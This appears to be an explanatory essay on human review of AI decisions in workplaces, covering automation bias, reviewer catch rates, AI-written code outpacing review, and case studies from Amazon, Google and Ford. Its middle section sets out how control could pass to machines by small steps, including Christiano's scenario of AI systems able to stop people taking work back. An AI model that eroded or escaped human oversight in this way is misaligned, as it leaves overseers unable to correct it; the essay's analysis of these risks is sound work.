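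The participants were students, but experts make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

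Radiologists can also trust a machine too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes another experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. If a radiologist and an AI system both suspect a tumour because of the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two unrelated signs would be. The two experiments are compatible because people can rely on a machine too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right, so telling them to trust it more, or less, would fix one problem and worsen the other.

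An explanation might help people tell these cases apart, but it can also make the machine more persuasive. Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation helps a reviewer catch mistakes only if she can compare it with something she knows. At the hypothetical circuit-board plant, if the explanation for delaying the hospital's order is that it saves an hour of resetting a line, the planner can judge whether saving the hour justifies the delay. If the explanation is only that the new order resembles a cluster of past orders, she has nothing to compare it with, and it may just reassure her.

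### Attending, recognising and acting in time

To stop a bad proposal, a reviewer has to pay attention to it, recognise that it is bad, and act before it takes effect. Her catch rate is the product of the three probabilities, where each applies only to the cases that got through the previous step. Suppose the planner looks properly at 60% of the bad proposals, recognises half of those as bad, and stops 80% of the ones she recognises before the line starts:

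0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24

She does a fair job at each step but still misses about three quarters of the bad proposals. Even if training taught her to recognise every bad proposal she looked at, she would catch only 48% of all bad proposals, because she would still overlook some and act too late on others.

Suppose that 1% of her 400 proposals a day are bad, and she catches about one of the four. If she also wrongly stops 5% of the good ones, or about 20, only one in 21 of her vetoes is correct. Her colleagues will come to see her as an obstacle, and she may start to doubt herself. By the earlier formula for the value of a review, with a gain of 10 from a good proposal and a loss of 40 from a bad one, her vetoes would give up about 200 in gains to prevent a loss of 40. A bad proposal would have to cause a loss of about 200 for her vetoes to do more good than harm.

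She also has little time. Even if the plant gave her an eight-hour shift without breaks, she would have only 72 seconds for each of the 400 orders. That is enough to check a delivery date but not to phone a customer. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 48 in a shift, or 12% of the total. If she chooses them at random, she will catch at most about 12% of the bad proposals on average, however skilled she is. To do better, she needs a way to find the proposals most likely to be wrong or to do the most damage. The merchants could have done better in a similar way, by concentrating on the most profitable fifth of their products.

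Time pressure can make people overrule software more often or less often. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that at Zara, each additional price category a manager had to set made managers of the company's own shops 6.8% more likely to overrule the software, but franchise managers 2.8% less likely. The managers of Zara's own shops seem to have fallen back on their old rule when they were busy. An overworked reviewer may therefore catch fewer of the software's mistakes, reject more of its good recommendations, or both.

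### What happened when programmers' output doubled?

Software companies are now testing what happens when machines produce more than people can check. Programmers usually propose a change to a program in a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before the change goes in. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

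The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. He and colleagues attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to the developers' own use of AI. The rest may or may not have been due to AI, because everyone's output was rising at the time. The typical pull request also got longer, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

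The total number of pull requests more than tripled, because the company also had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. About half still got an approval with no comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but silently approved twice as many as before. Automated reviewers had covered about 19% of pull requests and now covered 84%. On these figures, the number of pull requests that went through without human comment roughly quadrupled.

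Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it counts against the view that human review was preventing one.

The share of changes that were reversed stayed level while output grew, so the number of reversals per developer rose by about 40%. The level share doesn't show that human review was useless. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or AI may have written code with fewer serious faults. A company also reverses a change only if someone notices the problem and decides that reversing it is the best remedy. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss hidden defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Nobody counted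 how many faulty changes reviewers saw and approved, so we can't calculate from the study what share people caught before or after the target.

Reviewers engaged with a smaller share of AI-written changes, but they seem to have taken the ones they did engage with seriously. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month and found that AI-written ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance.

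Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with a trace. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen, to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with a trace of AI and to 46% for those without one. Reviewers may have had less time for all code, since they commented less even on changes that people had apparently written themselves. Some of those changes probably involved AI too, because AI use does not always leave a trace.

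Developers say much the same in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They describe more and larger changes to review, pressure to keep up, and colleagues who submit AI-written code without enough care. This leads to tiredness and reviews that are shallow or never happen. Many now use AI to help them review, but those who did reported no less difficulty keeping up, and developers worried about relying on it too much. One software company, StrongDM, has given up on human review of some code and tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

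Code is in some ways an easy case, because developers can test it automatically before using it and often undo a change in minutes. A factory that doubled the number of machine settings or design changes its engineers had to approve would face the same shortage of attention, and a mistake that ruins parts is harder to undo than a bad code change.

### Do people and AI do better together?

A person who corrects some of a machine's mistakes and never spoils its good work must improve on the machine's results, but experiments show that people working with AI often fail to do so. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did much better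 than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites an experiment in which the AI system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. People with the AI would score 69%, for example, if in every 100 cases they corrected 8 of its 27 mistakes (a catch rate of about 30%) but wrongly overruled 12 of its 73 correct answers (a false-veto rate of about 16%). Bad vetoes would outnumber good ones despite the lower rate, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

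The result depended largely on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that when people were better, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong about it. If so, AI progress moves more and more tasks into the group where adding a person makes the results worse.

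The type of task mattered too. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about human oversight of AI, reports that combinations of people and AI tended to lose accuracy when making decisions, but to do better than either party alone when creating something. Approving a schedule is a decision, while working out a new bracket with a design tool is closer to creation. The same paper reports that in the newest experiments, from 2022 and 2023, the combinations were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the best party alone. This left some hope that people were learning to work with AI, or that newer systems were easier to work with.

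More recent evidence doesn't support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, −0.35 means that an average combination would beat only about 36% of the better party's solo scores. The plausible range, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the older figure of −0.23, so there is no good evidence that the problem has got worse, but it also appears with this very different kind of AI.

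The negative figure comes from only the 171 results in experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the results varied greatly between experiments. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The new analysis closely agrees with the older study, which people compiled, and this makes a serious error less likely.

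A bigger limitation for industry is that most of these experiments measure average performance on ordinary cases, while a plant may want a reviewer mainly for strange and dangerous ones. There is little evidence that people excel at those either. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested people and AI together on three difficult tasks, using cases unlike those the AI had learned from. The people and the AI together did no better than the AI alone.

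Vaccaro and colleagues did find better results in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The improvement over people working alone was also larger when the AI gave an explanation, although that doesn't mean the explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Both findings are only correlations, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But they fit what happened at the car-parts retailer, where the merchants knew which new products would sell and the algorithm was better at almost everything else. George Mason University describes one way to divide that work, in which the merchants would choose which products to carry and the algorithm would decide how many of each to send to each store.

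## How could control pass to machines by small steps?

A plant manager who finds that human review costs more than it saves has a good reason to do less of it, and the plant makes more money as a result. In gradual ceding, real authority passes to machines through a long series of such decisions, none of which looks like a surrender of control. People could end up formally in charge of a company whose decisions they barely influence, without anyone having chosen this.

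### From Butler to Christiano

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals and that people were growing more subservient to them every day. He expected this to happen through people spending more and more of their lives building and tending machines, not through a revolt. He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that if people found this impossible, it proved that their servitude had already begun.

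Butler may have been half joking. As *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) points out, he suggested in another essay that evolving alongside machines might increase our physical and mental powers. His test of servitude is also too broad, because people can't do without wheat or sewers either, and depending on something is different from losing control over what it does.

Norbert Wiener took up Butler's warning when computers were spreading quickly through industry. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may be free to criticise a machine's actions but too slow for their criticism to matter. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner can switch it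 off at any time, but he could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand because he no longer senses the position of his limbs.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but these don't go together. Wiener thought that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master, even though the master would have had complete formal authority.

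Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose draughts-playing program was one of Wiener's main examples, replied in *Science* a few months later. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that any apparent intentions come from its programmer (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Two decades later, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". But people can gradually cede control to a machine that has no will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by following his instructions exactly.

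The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential modern version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works better on goals people can measure, such as a company's profit, than on what they actually care about, such as whether the company does any good. Christiano expects people to correct the measures until the whole system becomes too complex for them to correct. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Countries that slow down would fall behind the others, and leaders might one day find they have authority in name only. He was writing about whole societies, but much of his reasoning also applies to a single company.

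For a company, the argument has four premises:

1. **Each step pays.** The company does better by giving the machine slightly more authority, or by checking it slightly less.
2. **Steps are hard to undo.** After a while, people no longer have the skill, staff or information to take a decision back.
3. **One step leads to another.** Machines that control operational decisions come to shape design, and machines that shape design come to shape strategy.
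4. **Nobody stops it.** No step is large enough to make anyone object, and nobody is responsible for the total.

### Does each step pay?

In the earlier example, each of the machine's good proposals gains 10 and each bad one loses 40. The reviewer stops 70% of the bad proposals but also 5% of the good ones. The table shows the average value of a proposal as conditions change.

| Situation | Without review | With review |
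|---|---|---|
| 10% of proposals are bad | 5 | 7.35 |
| 1% are bad | 9.5 | 9.285 |
| 10% are bad again, and the reviewer now catches only 20% of them | 5 | 5.35 |
| 1% are bad, but each loses 4,000 | −30.1 | −2.6 |

Once only 1% of the proposals are bad, a sensible manager drops the review. Suppose the share of bad proposals later returns to 10%, perhaps because the plant has changed its suppliers. By then the reviewer has not examined a proposal for two years, and her catch rate has fallen to 0.2. If the manager brings her back, a proposal is worth 5.35, compared with 7.35 if she had kept her skill.

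The manager may still have been right to drop the review, even if he had foreseen the whole loss of skill. He gained 0.215 per proposal while the machine was working well and lost 2 per proposal when it was not, assuming he noticed the change immediately. Dropping the review is therefore better overall if the machine spends less than about 10% of its time in the bad state.

If each bad proposal loses 4,000, as in the last row of the table, the manager should keep the reviewer after all. He would do even better to stop using the machine, since rejecting every proposal loses nothing in this example.

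In a milder and more realistic case, one in a hundred bad proposals loses 4,000 and the others lose 40. A proposal is then worth about 9.10 without review and 9.17 with it, so the review just pays for itself. But only one proposal in 10,000 leads to the 4,000 loss. If the manager tests the machine for ten days on 400 proposals a day, there is about a two-thirds chance that he won't see one, so dropping the review will probably look profitable in the plant's records even though it isn't.

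Competition makes this mistake more tempting. A company that drops its reviewers saves their salaries immediately, while the disaster they would have prevented may be years away. A more careful rival could lose its customers before that disaster happens. This pressure is weaker where customers would themselves suffer from a mistake. A maker of hospital equipment, for example, may be willing to pay more for circuit boards from a plant that checks its work.

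Software can act too fast for people to review its decisions well. If it changes a machine's settings every second, the company can only slow it down, which loses much of the benefit of buying it, or check the results afterwards. Human review can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it, as it did at the software company that told its developers to double their output.

For routine operational decisions, there is good reason to believe that each step toward machine control often benefits the company. The case is weaker where failures are rare and very expensive, because the company has little experience to judge how much its reviewers help.

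### Can a company take a step back?

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic account of deskilling, the loss of a human ability because a machine now does the task. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then expect a person to take over when the automation fails. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved an industrial process from one level to another smoothly and with as few actions as possible, while beginners made it swing back and forth around its target. Physical skills like this fade without use, so an operator who has only watched the automation for years may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He also has to take over when the process is already going wrong and needs more skill than usual to control.

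Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have this experience. A plant could lose this experience even if nobody forgot anything, because people leave. If a tenth of a plant's planners leave every year, only about a third of those who made schedules by hand will still be there after ten years. An operator who joined the ENEOS plant in Yokkaichi after 2022 may never have spent a full shift adjusting its two valves.

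The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, although each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

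The study was not randomised, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which was also less than they had found unaided before. AI usually raises detection rates in trials, so something else, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload, may have lowered all the results in the later period. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to searching less carefully, a habit that would probably be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

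Even taken at face value, the fall in the doctors' detection rate was about a fifth, much smaller than the fall in the example. If the reviewer's catch rate of 0.7 fell by the same proportion, her restored review would be worth about 6.8 per proposal, not 5.35.

Pilots seem to lose some abilities much faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly still good, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This is more worrying for factories than it may seem, because someone who overrules a scheduler needs to diagnose problems and doesn't need manual skill.

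There is much less evidence from industry itself, and the closest case comes from office work. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied what happened when an organisation stopped using software that had done part of its accounting. Staff discovered how much they had forgotten, but found ways to recover that knowledge.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them practice in a simulator. In the example, reviewing a tenth of the proposals would cost only about 0.02 per proposal on average while the machine worked well. If that kept the reviewer's catch rate at 0.7, it would be worthwhile as long as the machine spent more than about 1% of its time in the bad state. However, she would see only 40 proposals a day, and on most days none of them would be bad. The plant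 would probably have to mix in some invented mistakes for her to practise on.

Christiano described a much more extreme kind of irreversibility on the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that if people delegate nearly all work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they will have no other way to get the work done, and the system will be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. A company that has replaced its planners with factory scheduling software faces only the first problem, at least for a while, because the software can't resist being switched off. The company can hire planners from another company, unless the whole industry stopped training them at the same time. So a step that one company could easily reverse may be very hard to reverse once the whole industry has taken it.

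### From assembly to design to strategy

Suppose the circuit-board company's AI system has records of how long every board took to assemble and where the faults occurred. Engineers in most factories already ask production staff what is cheap to build, since a part that costs a penny less may take a minute longer to fit. If the system can estimate the cost of building a draft design in seconds, the engineers may consult it dozens of times a day. It might estimate a high cost for placing a connector near the edge of the board, based on a pattern that nobody can see, and the engineers will move the connector. After a few hundred such changes, the engineers still approve every drawing, but the system's estimates have determined much of the design.

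Engineers have always designed around the price of steel without giving up any authority, but they can look that price up, while they have to take the system's estimate on trust. If the system underestimates the cost of repairing a board after sale, perhaps because it has data only from the factory, its estimate will steer them towards boards that are cheap to build and hard to repair.

Strategy could follow in the same way. The directors want to know which new products the company could make at a profit. The answer depends on design and manufacturing costs that only the system can estimate quickly, so they ask it for options. Suppose there are twelve plausible strategies and it presents three. The directors can choose freely, but only among those three. If the system picked the three at random, they would include the directors' favourite only a quarter of the time. A good system will do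 much better, but the directors can't tell how much better unless someone else draws up options too.

No study seems to follow a manufacturer through all of these stages, so the progression remains a hypothesis. It is also a slippery-slope argument, a kind that people often dismiss as a fallacy. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), is the standard analysis of when such arguments deserve to be taken seriously. Volokh defines a slippery slope as a case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose. The argument therefore depends on whether the people who decide later will stop at the line between scheduling and strategy, not on whether anyone can tell the two apart.

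One of Volokh's mechanisms applies well to factories. He imagines a town considering cameras on its street lamps. Of the voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with face recognition. However, 30% of each of the last two groups would vote against any cameras because of the cost. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would therefore fail with 42% of the vote, but cameras alone would pass with 56%. Once the town had paid for the cameras, adding face recognition at no extra cost would pass with 60%. People who voted for cameras but didn't want face recognition would have helped bring about the result they most opposed.

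A digital twin could play the same role as the cameras. Suppose a twin costs 10 and brings in 12 if used for scheduling and 6 if used to automate design. The company wouldn't buy it just to automate design, because it would lose 4. But once it has bought the twin for scheduling, automating design as well brings in another 6.

But a company, unlike an electorate, can have a single owner who knows what she wants. For her, adding face recognition to cameras she already has is simply a good use of the equipment. Even among voters, Volokh himself considers slippery slopes unlikely if everyone is fully rational, has unlimited time, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite. In that case, people who want cameras without face recognition can vote with one side to introduce the cameras and with the other to block face recognition.

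Companies often fail to meet these conditions. A finance director may prefer not to buy an AI system but, once the company has paid for one, want to use it for everything. Directors also have little time, so they study a few large changes and let small ones through. If only projects above a million euros need the board's approval, the board will never review ten extensions at 200,000 euros each.

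Small steps may also shift the balance of power. Volokh describes a public that opposes a handgun ban by 52.5% to 47.5%. If rules that make guns harder to buy reduce the share of gun owners from 50% to 40%, 53% will support the ban, even though no individual's attitude has changed. In a factory, the people most likely to defend manual planning are those who know how to do it, and each step towards automation leaves fewer of them.

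These mechanisms make further steps more likely but not inevitable, a distinction that *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* also makes. If a company has to take ten steps to go from letting machines handle scheduling to letting them set strategy, and each step has a 90% chance of following the one before, it has only about a 35% chance of taking all ten, though that is still a serious risk.

### Would anyone notice?

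The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how an organisation can drift towards an accident while everyone in it behaves sensibly. He pictured a company working within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, gives its staff more work than they can cope with, or has an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid overwork. Both tend to push the company towards the accident boundary, and usually nobody can see exactly where it is.

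One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had made separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the crew's duties. Each had reasons for their decision, but none could see how the decisions would combine.

Rasmussen thought that several layers of protection could hide the drift, because removing one layer has no visible effect while the others still work. If the digital twin tests every schedule and interlocks protect the machines, nothing happens on the day the planner at the circuit-board plant first approves a schedule without reading it. The written procedure is not evidence that she reads the schedules. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper, says that people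 in practice never follow rules to the letter.

Loss of authority may be even harder to notice than loss of safety, because no accident marks when it happens. If the machine's decisions are good, people may not find out that they can no longer overrule it until they have a reason to try. This supports Christiano's prediction that there may be no clear moment of failure.

But drift can also reverse. After the Zeebrugge disaster, regulators required ferries to have lights on the bridge that show whether the doors are closed. Rasmussen recommended making the boundary of safe operation visible in this way over general safety campaigns. Similarly, a company that regularly measured its reviewers' catch rate would see it fall from 0.7 to 0.2 while there was still time to act.

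### Why might the climb stop?

Some of the higher steps are large. Buying a battery factory, unlike adjusting a schedule, requires a vote by the directors and loans from banks. At either point, someone can ask where the options came from. The machine could still influence the choice by drawing up the shortlist, but the directors would probably notice if they were giving up the decision itself.

The evidence that justifies the early steps is also scarce for higher-level decisions. The manager dropped his reviewer because he had measured the machine's error rate over thousands of proposals. A board makes too few major decisions to measure an error rate this way, so a company that delegated only on good evidence would stop well before handing over strategy. Some companies won't wait for good evidence, especially if their rivals seem to be doing well with AI. The machines will also improve. Wiener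 expected the human brain to remain better at some level for a long time, but he expected that this level "may shift upwards and upwards".

The physical world has slowed automation before. Samuel observed in 1981 that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had underestimated how hard it would be to connect computers to real factories. Even the most menial jobs depended on eyesight in ways that engineers struggled to copy. Meanwhile, computers spread through information processing, where Wiener had expected less of them. The difficulty with factories explains a delay of decades, but it gives less reason to expect a similar delay as automation moves from assembly to design and strategy. Those are mostly information processing, so software could take over much of a company's thinking while people still do much of the physical work.

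People can also decide in advance where to stop. Volokh argues that a constitutional right to own guns may make modest gun laws easier to pass, because gun owners need not fear that a ban will follow. He also suggests that a town could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition. Similarly, a company could keep its scheduling system away from its design files, or require that people draft at least one of the options the board considers. Engineers who trusted such a rule would have less reason to resist a useful scheduler.

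A board can repeal its own rule at its next meeting, whereas courts enforce a constitution against the legislature. The board would be most tempted to repeal the rule when competition was fierce and the machine had performed well for years, which is when the rule would matter most. A commitment is more likely to last if someone outside the company can enforce it, such as a customer with a contract, an insurer, a trade union or a regulator.

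## Has control passed to machines in real workplaces, and has it come back?

Control has passed to machines in real workplaces, and people have sometimes taken part of it back. Amazon handed much of its buying to software over several years, and the employees who did the buying saw it happening. Staff at Google's data centres wanted an AI system to act without them because carrying out its recommendations by hand was too much work. Ford relied too heavily on automated quality tools and then spent three years bringing in experienced engineers. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from leaked documents.

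### Amazon's buyers

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how much of a product to buy, which warehouses to put it in and what to pay for it. In 2012 the company's senior leaders began to ask whether software could do this better. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes the project that followed. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg story, describes how the treatment of overrides changed.

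| Period | What the software did | Formal authority over an order | Real authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2012 | Little | Vendor manager | Vendor manager |
| 2012 to 2015 | Began to show predictions in the manager's ordering tools | Vendor manager | Shared, since she could easily override it |
| From 2015 | Increasingly decided unless someone intervened | Vendor manager, but she had to justify an override and sometimes get a senior manager's approval | Mostly the software |

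Amazon had some evidence for handing over these decisions. Ralf Herbrich, who led the machine-learning team, tested each new method by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what people had ordered. The first methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, told Bloomberg that the software eventually became "a better model" than the old way.

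But the new rules also discouraged useful overrides. At first, a manager who heard that a brand was planning a marketing campaign could order more of its product. Later she had to defend the change, even though she had the kind of outside information that made merchants' overrides profitable for new car parts. Senior leaders also set targets for the share of decisions made without people, and a department could meet such a target by letting the software's mistakes through. No public figures show how many useful overrides Amazon lost this way.

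Amazon's leaders planned the whole change, so it was not unnoticed drift. According to TheWrap, an employee at a meeting about the targets asked whether everyone there should look for a different job. People laughed, but the presenter eventually agreed that the programme would reduce human involvement. Amazon (2020) says the programme's purpose is to free staff to build new products, not to cut jobs. The vendor managers could see where the steps were leading but seem to have had little say in whether to take the next one.

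### Amazon's warehouse managers

In 2026 Amazon was testing software that helps decide where warehouse employees work. Business Insider obtained internal documents and chat messages about the project and reported on them in June and July. *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises the June report. One of the tools, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags people to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Amazon's planners projected that it could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon later called these figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

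The fullest available summary of the July report is IT Home's Chinese-language article *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* ("Amazon's warehouse automation runs into trouble", 2026). At first the software only gave advice, and managers had both formal and real authority over staffing. Some kept more people in their area than the software recommended, and some asked engineers to turn off its automatic controls. According to Amazon's internal documents, some warehouses also hid working hours by editing time records.

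Amazon then began to track overrides more closely, and it tested a version that enforced the software's decisions. Soon after the first test, a warehouse manager wrote to ask that enforcement stop immediately, promising to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to turn it off temporarily. During the test, the warehouse manager could no longer decide staffing in her own building, but she could get that decision back by asking. Real authority had moved partly to the software and partly to whoever could turn enforcement off.

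Amazon's planners wanted to go further. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a planning document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." If Amazon did this, managers would also lose much of their formal authority over staffing, but they would probably still have to answer for their area's performance.

Amazon said the premise of the July report was wrong. Its spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was testing the tools at a small number of US sites to give managers better information, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. He said the quotations came from an early planning document and a chat channel with only a handful of managers, and did not describe how the system now works. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can let managers decide during a trial while planning to take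 that power away later. The planning document is good evidence of what some people at Amazon intended in early 2026, but not of what happened afterwards.

It is also unclear whether the managers were right to resist. Some of their complaints were about information the software lacked. It reacted to brief dips in the number of packages, and one manager asked if it accounted for the fact that a large, strong worker was better at some tasks than a small 67-year-old. Another complained that its staffing changes left packages circulating the building instead of going through the first time. But managers also wanted to keep workers to protect their own area's output, even if another area needed them more.

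Amazon's planners argued that they could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. The argument has some merit, because when a manager overrides a recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. However, Zalando solved the same problem with a randomised experiment that blocked its managers' discounts for about two weeks, so measuring the software doesn't require enforcing its decisions permanently. One of Amazon's measures of success for 2026 was a fall in the number of manual interventions, but that number would also fall if managers who were right gave up intervening.

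Amazon plans staffing at its North American sort centres with another system, ALAP, which has a more careful process for overrides. *Automating Amazon ATS Labor Planning with Serverless AWS*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes how it works. Every Monday, the software estimates 31 quantities, such as attendance and packages handled per hour, for each of more than 100 sites over the next 13 weeks. On Tuesday, local managers can submit overrides. Small ones go through automatically, while larger ones need approval from a regional manager, who sees their projected effect. Managers therefore have formal authority to change the software's estimates, which stand if nobody objects.

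Before ALAP, staff agreed on overrides in video calls and kept no systematic record. The platform now stores the old and new values, the reason and the name of the person who made the change. With these records, Amazon could work out which kinds of override help. AWS reports that planners spend about 70% less time on this work, but doesn't say whether the plans were better with or without the overrides. It also says the company is moving towards full automation with "minimal manual intervention".

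### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment. Staff checked the recommendations and carried them out by hand, so they had formal authority over each change and could stop it in practice. Google reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

The staff learned some useful habits from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling work over more machines. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they found the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The staff asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres.

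Every five minutes, the cooling software reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the best one that meets a set of safety limits. ITWeb reports that a local control system then verifies the chosen actions. Operators would have to make up to 288 decisions a day to approve them by hand. They still have formal authority, since they helped define the safety limits and can leave AI control whenever they like, but within those limits the software has real authority over the cooling.

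Switching off Google's software does not require anyone to have kept up an old skill, because the plant returns to its ordinary automatic rules. This makes the switch a better safeguard than the one at Yokkaichi, where a person used to adjust the valves by hand. The software can also do less damage because it discards actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence, and because Google confined it to a narrow operating range.

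Gasparik and colleagues report that average savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months as the system collected more data. The 40% from 2016 was higher, but it was a maximum, and the narrower range may also have reduced savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are often not comparable and may be of little use to other operators in predicting their own savings. Google's 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark. *Energy-Efficient Cooling* describes how Google and the equipment maker Trane later adapted the approach to the chillers that cool large commercial buildings. Their trials at two sites saved about 9% and 13%.

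Google's operators handed a tedious job to the system and can still take it back. Google doesn't seem to have published how often they do. If they rarely take over, the system may be working well, or they may have stopped questioning it. The first explanation is more likely because the task is narrow, the results show up quickly in energy use, and independent limits catch dangerous settings.

### Ford's engineers

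The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) gives details that only partly support the many June 2026 headlines saying Ford replaced its engineers with AI, regretted it and hired them back. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, did tell reporters that the company had mistakenly believed it could bring in AI and still make a high-quality product. But he was vague about why the experienced engineers had left. Ford had cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, and nobody has shown how many of those jobs AI was meant to take over.

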